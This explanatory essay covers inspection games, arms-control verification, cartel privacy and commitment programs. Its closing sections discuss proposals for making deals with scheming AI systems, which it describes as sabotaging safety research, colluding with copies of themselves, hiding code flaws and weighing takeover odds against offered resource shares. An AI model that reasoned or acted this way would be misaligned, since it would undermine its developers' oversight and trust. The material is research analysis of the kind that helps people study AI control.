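Inspections are harder to plan when they are few and the other side can count them. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

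Suppose the season has two halves, B has one inspection, and A can grab in only one half. If A couldn't see the inspection, B could choose a half at random, and the 50% chance of detection would deter A. But if A sees B inspect in the first half, it can safely grab in the second. B therefore saves its inspection for the second half with probability 0.75. If A grabs in the first half, it expects 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 60 = 7.5 units. If A waits, there is a 25% chance that B uses its inspection in the first half and A can then grab safely, so A also expects 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 units.

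*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for any number of periods and inspections. The table applies it to a year in which A can grab in at most one month and sees every visit.

| Inspections in 12 months | A's average gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 |

If A couldn't see the visits, four random inspections would be enough to deter it.

Von Stengel also considers repeated violations, such as stealing nuclear material in stages until there is enough for a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violation would have gained, the inspector's best plan depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many thefts it has missed. If the inspector can commit to the plan, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain.

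### When inspectors learn too much

Inspectors may learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. For example, someone looking for an illegal pump may notice where A's sluice is easiest to sabotage. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. They don't think fear of secret cheating alone can explain why agreements are so rare, because a state could let inspectors in until its rival was satisfied.

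In one model, a state may secretly arm, and its rival may respond by fighting, imposing sanctions or arming too. An agreement has to make new arms visible enough that arming isn't worthwhile, without revealing so much that the rival would rather attack.

Suppose the two states dispute a prize worth 1 per period, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Conflict would leave the rival with 5 and the first state with 3, and destroy the other 2. An attempt to arm costs the first state 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Success would raise its conflict payoff from 3 to 8. If τ is the chance that the rival detects an unsuccessful attempt, the first state will keep the agreement if

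0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 3) − 0.1.

The 2 on the left is the savings from peace. The rival can offer this as a reward for compliance and withdraw it if the attempt to arm succeeds or is detected. The right side is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The inequality holds if τ is at least 0.56.

If the rival's spies can detect that much on their own, the states don't need inspections. Suppose instead that the spies would detect only 20% of attempts, and that every 10 percentage points inspectors add lowers the inspected state's payoff from conflict by 0.1 units and raises its rival's by the same amount. An agreement is then possible if the detection rate is between 66% and 81%. The minimum is higher than 56% because being exposed gives the inspected state more to gain from new arms. Above 81%, the rival can gain so much by attacking that no division of the prize satisfies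 both sides.

If every 10 percentage points of detection shifts 0.2 units, the inspected state will comply only if the detection rate is at least 84%, but the rival will refrain from attacking only if the rate is at most 51%, so no agreement can meet both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect, some imperfect level of inspection always makes an agreement possible, however great the temptation to cheat. They get similar results when they extend the model to two states that can both arm.

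Their first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. This office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspections would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

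Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had posed no risk to the Iraqi regime. This is hard to establish, since Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes after sanctions ended and would have had to accept intrusive inspections permanently. But the case shows that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when the inspected party has other secrets to protect.

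The negotiations over the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, show how better design can reduce the danger. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. The United States later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The two sides then reached an agreement, although everyone understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

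Another remedy is a third party that reports only whether a state has complied, much as auditors checked the citric acid cartel's figures. Both sides have to trust the third party, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Other obstacles were also present, so not all of that arming can be attributed to the danger of inspections. Earlier scholars emphasised domestic politics, and according to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point to technologies with both civilian and military uses, which states may not want to limit because they value the civilian uses.

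### When more information helps a cheat

Extra information can also undermine an agreement by showing each party when cheating would benefit it most. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, noticed that some cartels seemed to avoid learning too much about their members. At meetings of the isostatic graphite cartel's Italian branch, companies passed round a calculator and each secretly added its sales, so everyone saw only the total. The copper plumbing tubes cartel at first collected figures from each producer, but later used a statistical bureau that returned only aggregates.

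Sugaya and Wolitzky explain this with a cartel in which each firm has a home market and promises to stay out of the others. One of their examples has ten markets. Supplying the home market costs a firm nothing, and supplying another market costs 1 per unit. At any time, demand is strong in half the markets and weak in the rest.

If each market has an 80% chance of staying as it is from one period to the next, firms charge 1.9 at home after strong demand and 1.6 after weak demand. A cheating firm that knows only total sales can't tell whether demand was strong or weak in most foreign markets. It does best by charging just under 1.6 in all of those markets, which earns it about 1.14 per market. If it sees every firm's sales, it can charge just under 1.9 in the strong markets and earn about 1.34 per market on average. These higher earnings from cheating raise the lowest discount factor at which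 all ten firms stay at home from about 0.79 to 0.81.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's general result is that better information does not help a cartel but can help a firm that cheats on it. To get this result, they assume that a firm always notices a rival entering its home market, and that it can set the best price at home without knowing about the other firms. They also assume that firms can see each other's costs, which lets them punish a cheat as harshly as possible, and that the signals meet a technical condition.

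These conditions are restrictive. At the reservoir, A and B draw from the same pool, so B needs a meter or a gauge to notice a grab. The result would fit better if each user had its own spring and noticed any intruder immediately. Users could then use published water levels only to judge when the other's spring was worth raiding.

When firms sometimes fail to notice an intruder, better information helps them catch cheats but also helps the cheats plan. In another of the paper's examples, an intermediate level of precision makes the cartel easiest to sustain. This level is lower when demand changes slowly, because firms can then learn more about current conditions from old sales figures.

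Privacy can help even when demand and costs never change. Suppose a firm alternates between a low price that keeps a rival out and a high price that would attract it. The rival enters when it knows the price is about to be high, but stays out if it thinks each price is equally likely. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a version of this result for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though they say a more complicated plan would widen the range.

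The finding is consistent with the usual view that better public signals help. If everyone acts only on public information, the parties can agree to ignore any detail that would cause trouble, but nobody can make a firm ignore what it has learned privately.

The evidence from real cartels is suggestive at best. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on aggregated figures also divided the market into home territories or customers, compared with 10 of 20 others, but the difference isn't statistically significant. One of those ten was the lysine cartel, whose members saw each other's sales figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky also mention a simpler explanation for the secrecy, that firms may be more willing to report their sales if rivals will see only the total.

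### The Washington Naval Treaty

The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could check compliance without inspectors. The treaty limited the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, which came to 525,000 tons each for the first two and 315,000 for Japan. France and Italy also signed, with smaller limits.

A ratio suited the problem because a navy's strength depends on the size of its rivals' fleets. If every country cuts its fleet by the same fraction, they all save money and their relative strength stays the same. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that by accepting a limit on its own fleet, Japan could get the Americans to reduce theirs.

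Britain and Japan welcomed a pause in battleship building but initially resisted the 5:5:3 ratio, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's secret instructions, which included the lowest ratio Japan would accept, so the American negotiators knew how far they could push.

Equal tonnage isn't equally useful everywhere. The American west coast is 5,000 miles or more from the western Pacific, so an American fleet fighting there would need bases. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the United States gave up the right to fortify Guam in return for Japan's acceptance of the 5:3 tonnage ratio. This made the ratio more favourable to Japan in its own waters than the tonnage figures suggest.

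The treaty had no inspectors because nobody thought it needed them. Coe and Vaynman quote British, French and American officials who all thought large warships were hard to hide. Shipyards built them in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers would reveal a violation long before the ship was ready.

Armies and air forces were harder to limit. Conscripts could return to uniform quickly, and factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The conferences produced no agreement on land or air forces.

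Several Japanese and Italian heavy cruisers of the 1920s exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. The British Admiralty conceded that spies might miss small excesses in tonnage but expected them to notice large ones. In the inspection formula, G was small for an extra thousand tons, so a low chance of detection was acceptable.

Countries could also compete legally in ships that the ratio didn't cover. The 1922 treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, and navies kept building them. The London treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap by setting tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with holding down spending on large warships for over a decade, even though other kinds of arming continued.

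Japan, which had long resented its smaller share, formally renounced the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*. Time reported that the Washington and London treaties would both lapse on 31 December 1936. Inspectors couldn't have prevented the withdrawal, because Japan wasn't hiding its decision. But the two years' notice gave the other navies time to plan their own ships before the limits expired.

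## Can promises that depend on the other side's promises replace monitoring?

Gauges and inspectors are meant to catch either party taking more than its share of water. A and B could instead check, before the season starts, what each has bound itself to do. Suppose each writes a computer program to run its own sluice, and each program reads the other's code before the sluices open for a single season. B's program can't measure how much water A draws, but it can read the instructions that A's sluice will follow.

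Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that this can sustain cooperation in a game played only once. Both users submit the same text, which tells the sluice to keep to the agreed share if the other program is identical and to grab if it isn't. With these programs, A gets 60 units and B gets 40. If A submits anything else, B's program grabs and A gets at most 25. Neither user has to be patient, because the response to a planned grab comes in the same season.

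The two texts can be identical even though the shares differ, because each program can check which player is using it. Tennenholtz proved that programs like these can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the reservoir, that includes every split that gives each user at least 25 units.

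Some conditional promises contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by making each promise respond to the other promise rather than to the action that results from it. In one example, a divorcing couple choose lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. Every pair of choices has a definite result, and both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

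They prove that every two-player game with finitely many strategies has a set of such devices whose equilibria cover all feasible payoffs in which each player gets at least the minimum the other can hold it to. Each player can also decline to commit. The theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's because the players can draw lots together. Suppose that when one player fights and the other gives way, the first gets 10 and the second gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Players who randomise separately, with the same odds, can average at most about 3.1 each. If they draw lots for who fights, they average 5 each.

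The players can hold the draw without a referee. Each player's device can contain a 0 or a 1. The first player fights if the numbers match, and the second fights if they differ. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other can't change the odds.

### Programs that don't have to match

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the two programs will defect against each other. At the reservoir, the users would lose half their water if B's text had even an extra space.

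One remedy is a program that keeps to its share only if it can prove, within a limit on the proof's length, that the other program will keep to its share too. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will both find the proof if the limit is generous enough, so they don't wait for each other forever.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, showed that in the particular proof system they specify, this program defects against its mirror image. The mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must do opposite things. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The mirror image cooperates and loses because it can't find a proof of the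 defection within its limit.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs may also be infeasible when the other program is something like a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that runs the other program instead of reasoning about it. With a small probability ε, it keeps to its share without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program acts towards it and does the same.

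If both users submit this program, each simulation may start another. With ε at 5%, the chain lasts 19 simulations on average and ends with a program that keeps to its share. Each earlier program copies the result of its simulation, so both users keep the agreement even if their programs are worded differently.

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The approach works only if ε is small enough. Suppose A's program grabs with a small probability x. A gains 30x units on average. B's program simulates a grab with probability (1 − ε)x and then grabs too, so A loses 40 units each time. A therefore gains overall from occasional grabbing if ε is above a quarter, and B does if ε is above a third.

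With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those has to simulate two more. At an ε of 5%, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game they simulate. The programs can then respond to longer histories and sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can force on it. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's matching programs can.

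### Is this the program that will run?

B no longer has to measure how much water A takes, but it has to know that the program it read controls A's sluice and that A has no other way to take water. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) names the first requirement as an obstacle to using such programs in practice.

Duclaux and colleagues show that if programs reveal too little and nobody randomises, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. Programs reveal too little in this sense when A could replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to B but takes any action A likes, and B could do the same to A. In a single season at the reservoir, both users would then grab. The problem could arise if B can only test A's program on sample cases, because A could write a program that behaves well on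 the samples and grabs otherwise. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real season.

The check doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose A can swap its program after showing it, and B's program detects the swap with probability c before the sluices open. A gets 90 units if the swap succeeds and 25 if it fails, so A does better by keeping its promise if

c ≥ (90 − 60) / (90 − 25) = 0.46.

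For B, the threshold is 0.57. These thresholds equal the discount factors that sustain the 60/40 split when every action is visible. The arithmetic is the same whether punishment is certain but delayed, as it was in that case, or immediate but only occasional, as it is here. Bagwell's argument about noisy commitments is weaker here because B's program must act on a bad reading even if B would dismiss it as an error.

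### Showing a secret only to a bound partner

Reading the other side's promises doesn't help much if the parties can't tell which deal is acceptable. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.4 if weak and 0.7 if strong. Country 2 will therefore accept 0.3 if weak but needs 0.6 if strong. Country 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that Country 2 is weak, so it offers 0.3, and a strong Country 2 fights.

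Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but this carries the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't risk an attack if it had to guess the weak site, but it would attack once it knew. A strong Country 2 therefore keeps inspectors out and goes to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses information only to certain other devices. Country 2 could reveal everything to a device that is bound not to exploit the weak point and to give a strong Country 2, say, 0.65, up from 0.6. Country 1 would average 0.63 instead of 0.60 because it would no longer fight.

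Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows which payoffs conditional commitments can sustain when players can't prove what they know. The payoffs must be feasible, be good enough for each player to accept, and give nobody a reason to lie about private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that conditional disclosure removes this last requirement, assuming that a player can hide a fact but can't fake one.

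They also describe a program that does this by simulation, without requiring an exact match. If it cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, a player can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

Showing the program could reveal the secret it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what the devices agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete its contents. The agents would then need to verify the box.

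### When the promises clash

None of these theorems determines how the parties divide the total. If A's program accepts only 60/40 and B's accepts only 50/50, both grab and each gets 25 units, even though each program read the other perfectly and nobody lied.

A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example similar to Schelling's crossing letters. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands clashed, but this would encourage the other to demand more.

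The centre's main proposal is the safe Pareto improvement. It changes a game so that, however the original would have turned out, every player does at least as well as they would have, and in at least one case someone does better. The players don't have to agree on what would be fair.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) illustrates the idea with two countries that dispute a newly ice-free sea passage. Each can announce a claim to the disputed part or send its navy. The table gives the payoffs to Countries 1 and 2, with the improved payoffs after the arrow.

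| | Country 2 announces | Country 2 sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 announces | 2, 2 → 3.2, 3.2 | 0, 5 → 2, 5 |
| Country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 → 5, 2 | −10, −10 → −4, −4 |

To get the improved payoffs, the countries play the game on paper. Each secretly writes "announce" or "navy", and they have promised in advance to carry out a particular plan for each combination. Some plans use an option that neither country would normally choose, claiming the whole passage, including the other's waters. If both claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. So if Country 1 writes "navy" and Country 2 writes "announce", they hold a lottery that gives Country 1 the 8 and Country 2 the −1 with probability two-thirds, and the reverse with probability one-third. On average, Country 1 gets 5 and Country 2 gets 2.

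If both write "navy", they toss a coin to decide whether to fight or share the disputed part, which gives each −4 on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this case, but their formula gives −4.

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. No old payoff in the table is above 5, so the new one is never lower. The formula changes only the scale of the payoffs, so each country faces the same choice in the paper game as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that both countries would write down what they would otherwise have done. They also assume that players ignore dominated actions, so neither country would normally claim the other's waters.

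An outside observer can check afterwards whether the countries carried out the plan. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three kinds of promises that can be checked this way and ask how much computation it takes to find out whether a given game allows a safe Pareto improvement.

| What the players promise | How hard it is to tell whether an improvement exists |
|---|---|
| Not to use certain actions | NP-complete |
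| To carry out the result of a paper game, with lotteries | Polynomial time |
| To carry out the result of a paper game, without lotteries | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| One player acts on what it would otherwise have done | NP-hard |
| All players replace the outcome they would otherwise have reached | Polynomial time |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows manageably as the game gets larger. For NP-hard problems, which include the NP-complete ones, every known method can take impractically long on some large games. Even checking whether a proposed ban on certain actions is a safe improvement is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and no known method does that in polynomial time.

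For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also work out when a paper game with lotteries can help. It can always help if every outcome the players might reach could be improved for one of them without hurting the other. It can never help if two or more outcomes with different payoffs can't be improved in this way.

This can rule out any improvement at the reservoir. Suppose A and B might end up with a 60/40 split, a 50/50 split or a clash that leaves each with 25. The first two splits use all the water, so an improvement has to leave A's 60 and 50 unchanged. If each new payoff is a multiple of the old one plus a constant, keeping those two payoffs fixed also fixes every other payoff, including the 25. The sea passage is different because the countries had not taken the larger gains available from claiming all of it.

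If both users could prove what they would otherwise have done, they could replace the clash with something better. Such proof is sometimes possible, for example if a player had planned to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld concede that it is a strong assumption.

Promises that depend on the other side's promises don't replace monitoring either. A warship in a disputed passage is easy to see, but B can't tell from its noisy gauge whether A kept a promise to draw no more than 60 units.

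### Renegotiating after a clash

Programs that can read each other could use what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls renegotiation. Each program keeps its demand but adds a clause that applies only when the other program has one too. If their demands clash, each proposes outcomes that are better for both sides, and they adopt one if their proposals match.

The agenda cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that, under certain conditions, players prefer a version of renegotiation that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in to the other's demand. Suppose A demands 60 of 100 units and B demands 50. A would get 50 by giving in and B would get 40, so renegotiation gives A at least 50 and B at least 40, instead of 25 each.

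But A might now demand more. If A demanded 75 units, it would still be sure of at least 50 after a clash, while B would be sure of only 25. Without the clause, demanding 75 would risk leaving A with 25. So B will want to know that A's demand doesn't depend on whether B has a renegotiation clause. The agenda doesn't specify exactly what condition B should insist on.

### When to commit, and when to stop listening

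In the models so far, the players choose their programs at the same time. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) lets two AI agents also choose when to commit. The bargaining starts once each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. Each program then reports a demand and what its owner will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they have locked in incompatible demands, both carry out their plans for failure.

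Before that point, an agent can commit to a complete program or only to limits on it, such as never accepting less than half. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit, and it can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments.

By closing a channel, an agent can gain the advantage that Schelling saw in being unable to receive messages. Suppose A wants to bind itself to an even split of the reservoir but needs another month to write the program. B could bind itself to 70 units now. If A hears about this in time, it will accept 30 units, since a clash would give it 25. If A doesn't hear, it will commit to the even split and both will get 25. B can also wait and get 50. With q as the chance that A hears, B gains by committing early if

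70q + 25(1 − q) > 50,

which means that q must be above 0.56. By closing its channel, A can bring q below this level and make B wait. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because B might do the same.

In the model, all commitments are fully credible and neither agent has private information. DiGiovanni accepts that real agents will differ on both points, but he doesn't expect either difference to change much about which interventions are most promising, such as safe Pareto improvements. The model also covers only two agents at a time, which leaves out their reputations with others, and it doesn't include the choices of the agents' developers.

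In the reservoir example, A only has to convince B that A will probably not hear, not that the channel is certainly closed. Private information matters more than full credibility. Suppose q is 0.5 and B has a hidden well that raises its conflict payoff to 35. B then expects 52.5 units from committing early, compared with 47.5 without the well, so it commits if it has the well and waits if it doesn't. When B commits, half the time A doesn't hear and they clash. Because A doesn't know whether B has a well, it can't tell whether closing the channel will protect it or lead to a clash.

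A renegotiation clause could still help after such a clash, whatever caused it. But A would have to offer B more than 35 units to make both better off, and A might offer only 30 if it doesn't know about the well.

DiGiovanni also doesn't assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium or predict each other's commitments correctly. This is an important difference from the folk theorems, which show that a pair of matching promises can hold but not how two parties who write their programs separately would arrive at the same pair.

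## What if only one side can check the other?

When two users' programs can read each other, both users can know what will happen before the sluices open. They don't have this protection when one user delivers now and the other pays later. Suppose A gives B 20 units of water in a dry spring. B uses them to save a crop worth the equivalent of 50 units and promises to pay A 30 after the harvest. B can see the water arrive, but A won't know whether B will pay until long after the water is gone.

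If B keeps its promise to pay, A gains 10 units and B gains 20. If B breaks it, A loses 20 and B gains 50. When they trade only once and nothing penalises B, B does better by not paying. A expects this and refuses to trade, so they miss out on a combined gain of 30 units.

A may still think there is some chance that B is honest. With p as A's estimate of the chance of payment, c as the cost of performing and s as the promised payment, performing is worthwhile for A if

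p ≥ c / s.

Here p must be at least 20/30, or 67%. If B promises 40 units instead of 30, 50% is enough. Even if B promises the whole crop, p must be at least 40%.

But a larger promise is also more tempting to break. Suppose B would lose between 0 and 80 units by breaking a promise, with every amount equally likely as far as A knows, and B keeps the promise only if this loss would exceed the amount promised. A promise of 30 is then worth 18.75 units to A on average, a promise of 40 is worth 20, and a promise of 50 is worth 18.75 again. Only a promise of exactly 40 is worth enough to persuade A. If B's maximum possible loss were below 80, no promise would be worth enough.

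### Ways to secure a later payment

They could trade in stages. If A delivers 2 units at a time and B pays 3 after each delivery, A never risks more than 2. B gains 2 units from each completed stage, so it will pay if there is always at least a 60% chance of another stage. If both know which stage is the last, B won't pay for that one, so A won't deliver it. B then has no reason to pay for the stage before, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier stage. Some goods can't be delivered in stages. A person who sells a secret can't take back the first half if the buyer stops paying.

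B could instead hand over a hostage, something it loses if it doesn't pay. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how hostages support exchange and distinguished such commitments from threats, which parties use to get ahead of a rival. If B gives A pump parts worth 35 units to B, B will pay 30 to get them back. If the parts are useless to A, A has no reason to keep them after B pays, but they don't cover A's loss if B defaults. If A could sell them for 35, A would be covered, but A might take the payment and keep the parts.

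With escrow, B deposits money worth the 30 units with a bank, which pays A once the water arrives. This works only if B has the money before the harvest, the bank can tell whether A delivered, and both parties trust the bank.

B may also pay to protect its reputation with later partners, provided they hear about a default and care about it. Medieval merchants organised guilds partly for this reason. A ruler who robbed one trader might lose only that trader's business, but a guild could withdraw everyone's. *Greif, Milgrom, and Weingast*, adambrown.info's summary of an economic study of these guilds, explains that rulers benefited because guilds made their promises credible, so the theory predicts that rulers would encourage guilds to form. Trade increased after guilds formed, which is hard to explain if they were only cartels.

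Reputation is weakest when one deal is worth more than all later business. A comment on *Strategy-stealing argument against AI dealmaking* points out that a long record of kept promises may mean little if the relationship is likely to end soon after the stakes become large.

### Offering an AI system a share

This is a serious problem for proposals to bargain with misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers didn't intend. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers systems that behave well most of the time but secretly undermine safety work when they can.

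The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws and reveal any signals it uses to collude with copies of itself. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had cooperated.

Redwood Research expects such deals to be most useful with an AI that acts strategically and would otherwise sabotage safety work. The developer must be able to teach the AI about the deal so that it complies in other conversations. The AI should have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor that shares its goals. It must also trust the developer to some extent and want something that people can provide without giving up much and don't find abhorrent.

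An AI like this has poor alternatives. It can expect more capable systems to replace it soon. It could help one of them take over, but that system may have different goals, and the two can't negotiate in advance. It could secretly try to pass its goals on to its successor, but its developer has already tried openly to give an AI the goals it wanted and failed.

How much the developer must offer depends on how much the AI values additional resources. Suppose the AI would get everything if it took over and nothing if it failed, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that people would honour a deal. Its preferences are linear if half of all resources are worth half as much to it as all of them. They show diminishing returns if each additional resource is worth less to it than the last. In the last column, for example, value rises with the square root of the share, so a quarter of all resources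 is worth half as much as all of them.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Share needed with linear preferences | Share needed with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% |

If the AI thinks payment is less likely than a successful takeover, no share is large enough in either column.

An AI with linear preferences may still accept a small share if its help makes a large difference. Suppose people have a 60% chance of staying in control, a later AI has a 39% chance of taking over, and the early AI has a 1% chance. With the early AI's help, people's chance rises to 80%, and they promise it 5% of all resources in return. If they keep the promise, the early AI gets 4% of resources on average instead of 1%, and people get 76% instead of 60%. These gains come at the expense of the later AI, which can't make a better offer because it isn't there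 yet.

This works because the two AIs want different things. If they had the same goals, the early AI would count the later one's takeover as its own success and expect 40% without a deal. It would then need a 25% share to help, leaving people with the same 60% as before. Redwood Research thinks the goals will probably differ, because many misaligned AIs may care about themselves or be unsure what they would want on reflection.

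*Agenda*, an outline of the institutions that such trades would need, describes a hypothetical AI that has a 20% chance of taking over and offers not to try in return for a fifth of the future. If the developers then reveal defences that cut its chances to 5%, its share shrinks accordingly. As in Fearon's account of war, each side's share depends on its prospects in a fight, so better security reduces what the developers must give up in a deal. For the same reason, an AI could gain by making itself more dangerous before it negotiates. *Agenda* identifies this problem of threats but doesn't solve it.

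### Is the offer real, and is the work complete?

The AI has to decide whether an offer is genuine, but the developer controls the AI's inputs and memory, and developers routinely test AI systems in invented situations. If only one in ten apparent offers is real, and the developer honours nine in ten of the real ones, the AI has a 9% chance of payment. To make confessing worthwhile, the promised payment would have to be about 11 times what the AI loses by confessing.

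Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests three policies. Developers could refuse to deceive AI systems in situations that resemble a genuine deal, though this would rule out some useful experiments. They could choose a string of text that they include only when everything they tell the AI is true, and prevent outside users from entering it. They could also promise to compensate any AI that harms its own interests by helping them, even if the situation was a test. This promise depends on somebody later discovering what the AI did. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops rules of this kind.

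According to the strategy-stealing argument, the developer could replace any honest way of making a deal with a deceptive one that would look the same to the AI. This objection is strong when the AI receives only text from its developer, but weaker if a convincing fake would cost more than the deal. An AI that does advanced AI research might be able to judge how hard particular evidence is to fake. It might also disregard the possibility that its whole world is a deception, since nothing it did would help in that case.

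Nardo (2025), discussing *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, compares faking an email from a trusted person with faking a video call. An AI with wide access to the outside world would be harder to fool but also harder to monitor.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at the AI company Anthropic. They let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But the money affected its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish. The result suggests that models may respond to an offer to be heard, but gives little evidence that they will work for a distant payment.

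The developer may not know whether the AI has done everything it promised. Evidence of misalignment is often easy to check. If an AI points out a flaw it hid in some code, an engineer can look at the code. But the engineer can't tell whether the AI has kept quiet about a second flaw, or whether its safety research is the best it can do. A promise not to attempt a takeover is hardest to verify, because the AI may be waiting for a better chance.

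Redwood Research would postpone the judgement. The developer would keep records of what the AI did and examine them years later with better tools. This doesn't suit an AI that wants its resources soon, and it works less well if the AI doubts it will be paid. Suppose full payment is worth 10 to the AI, and keeping one flaw secret is worth 2. If the AI is sure it will be paid in full unless it is caught, and paid nothing if it is, a 20% chance of detection is enough to make it reveal the flaw. If it thinks payment is 50% likely, detection has to be 40% likely. If it thinks payment is 20% likely, detection has to be certain.

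Mutual doubt can prevent a deal even when both sides are honest. Say some work costs the AI 20 and is worth 50 to the developer. An AI that thinks payment is 50% likely needs a promise of at least 40, but a developer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the work will be secretly incomplete, and therefore worthless, values it at only 35.

Negotiating is risky for the AI, because asking what it would get for confessing suggests that it has something to confess. *Agenda* therefore proposes that delegates for the two sides negotiate in a box like the one DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested, which would release only the agreement. The terms would still reveal something, since a small share suggests that the AI had poor alternatives. The AI would also have to trust whoever built the box, probably the developer.

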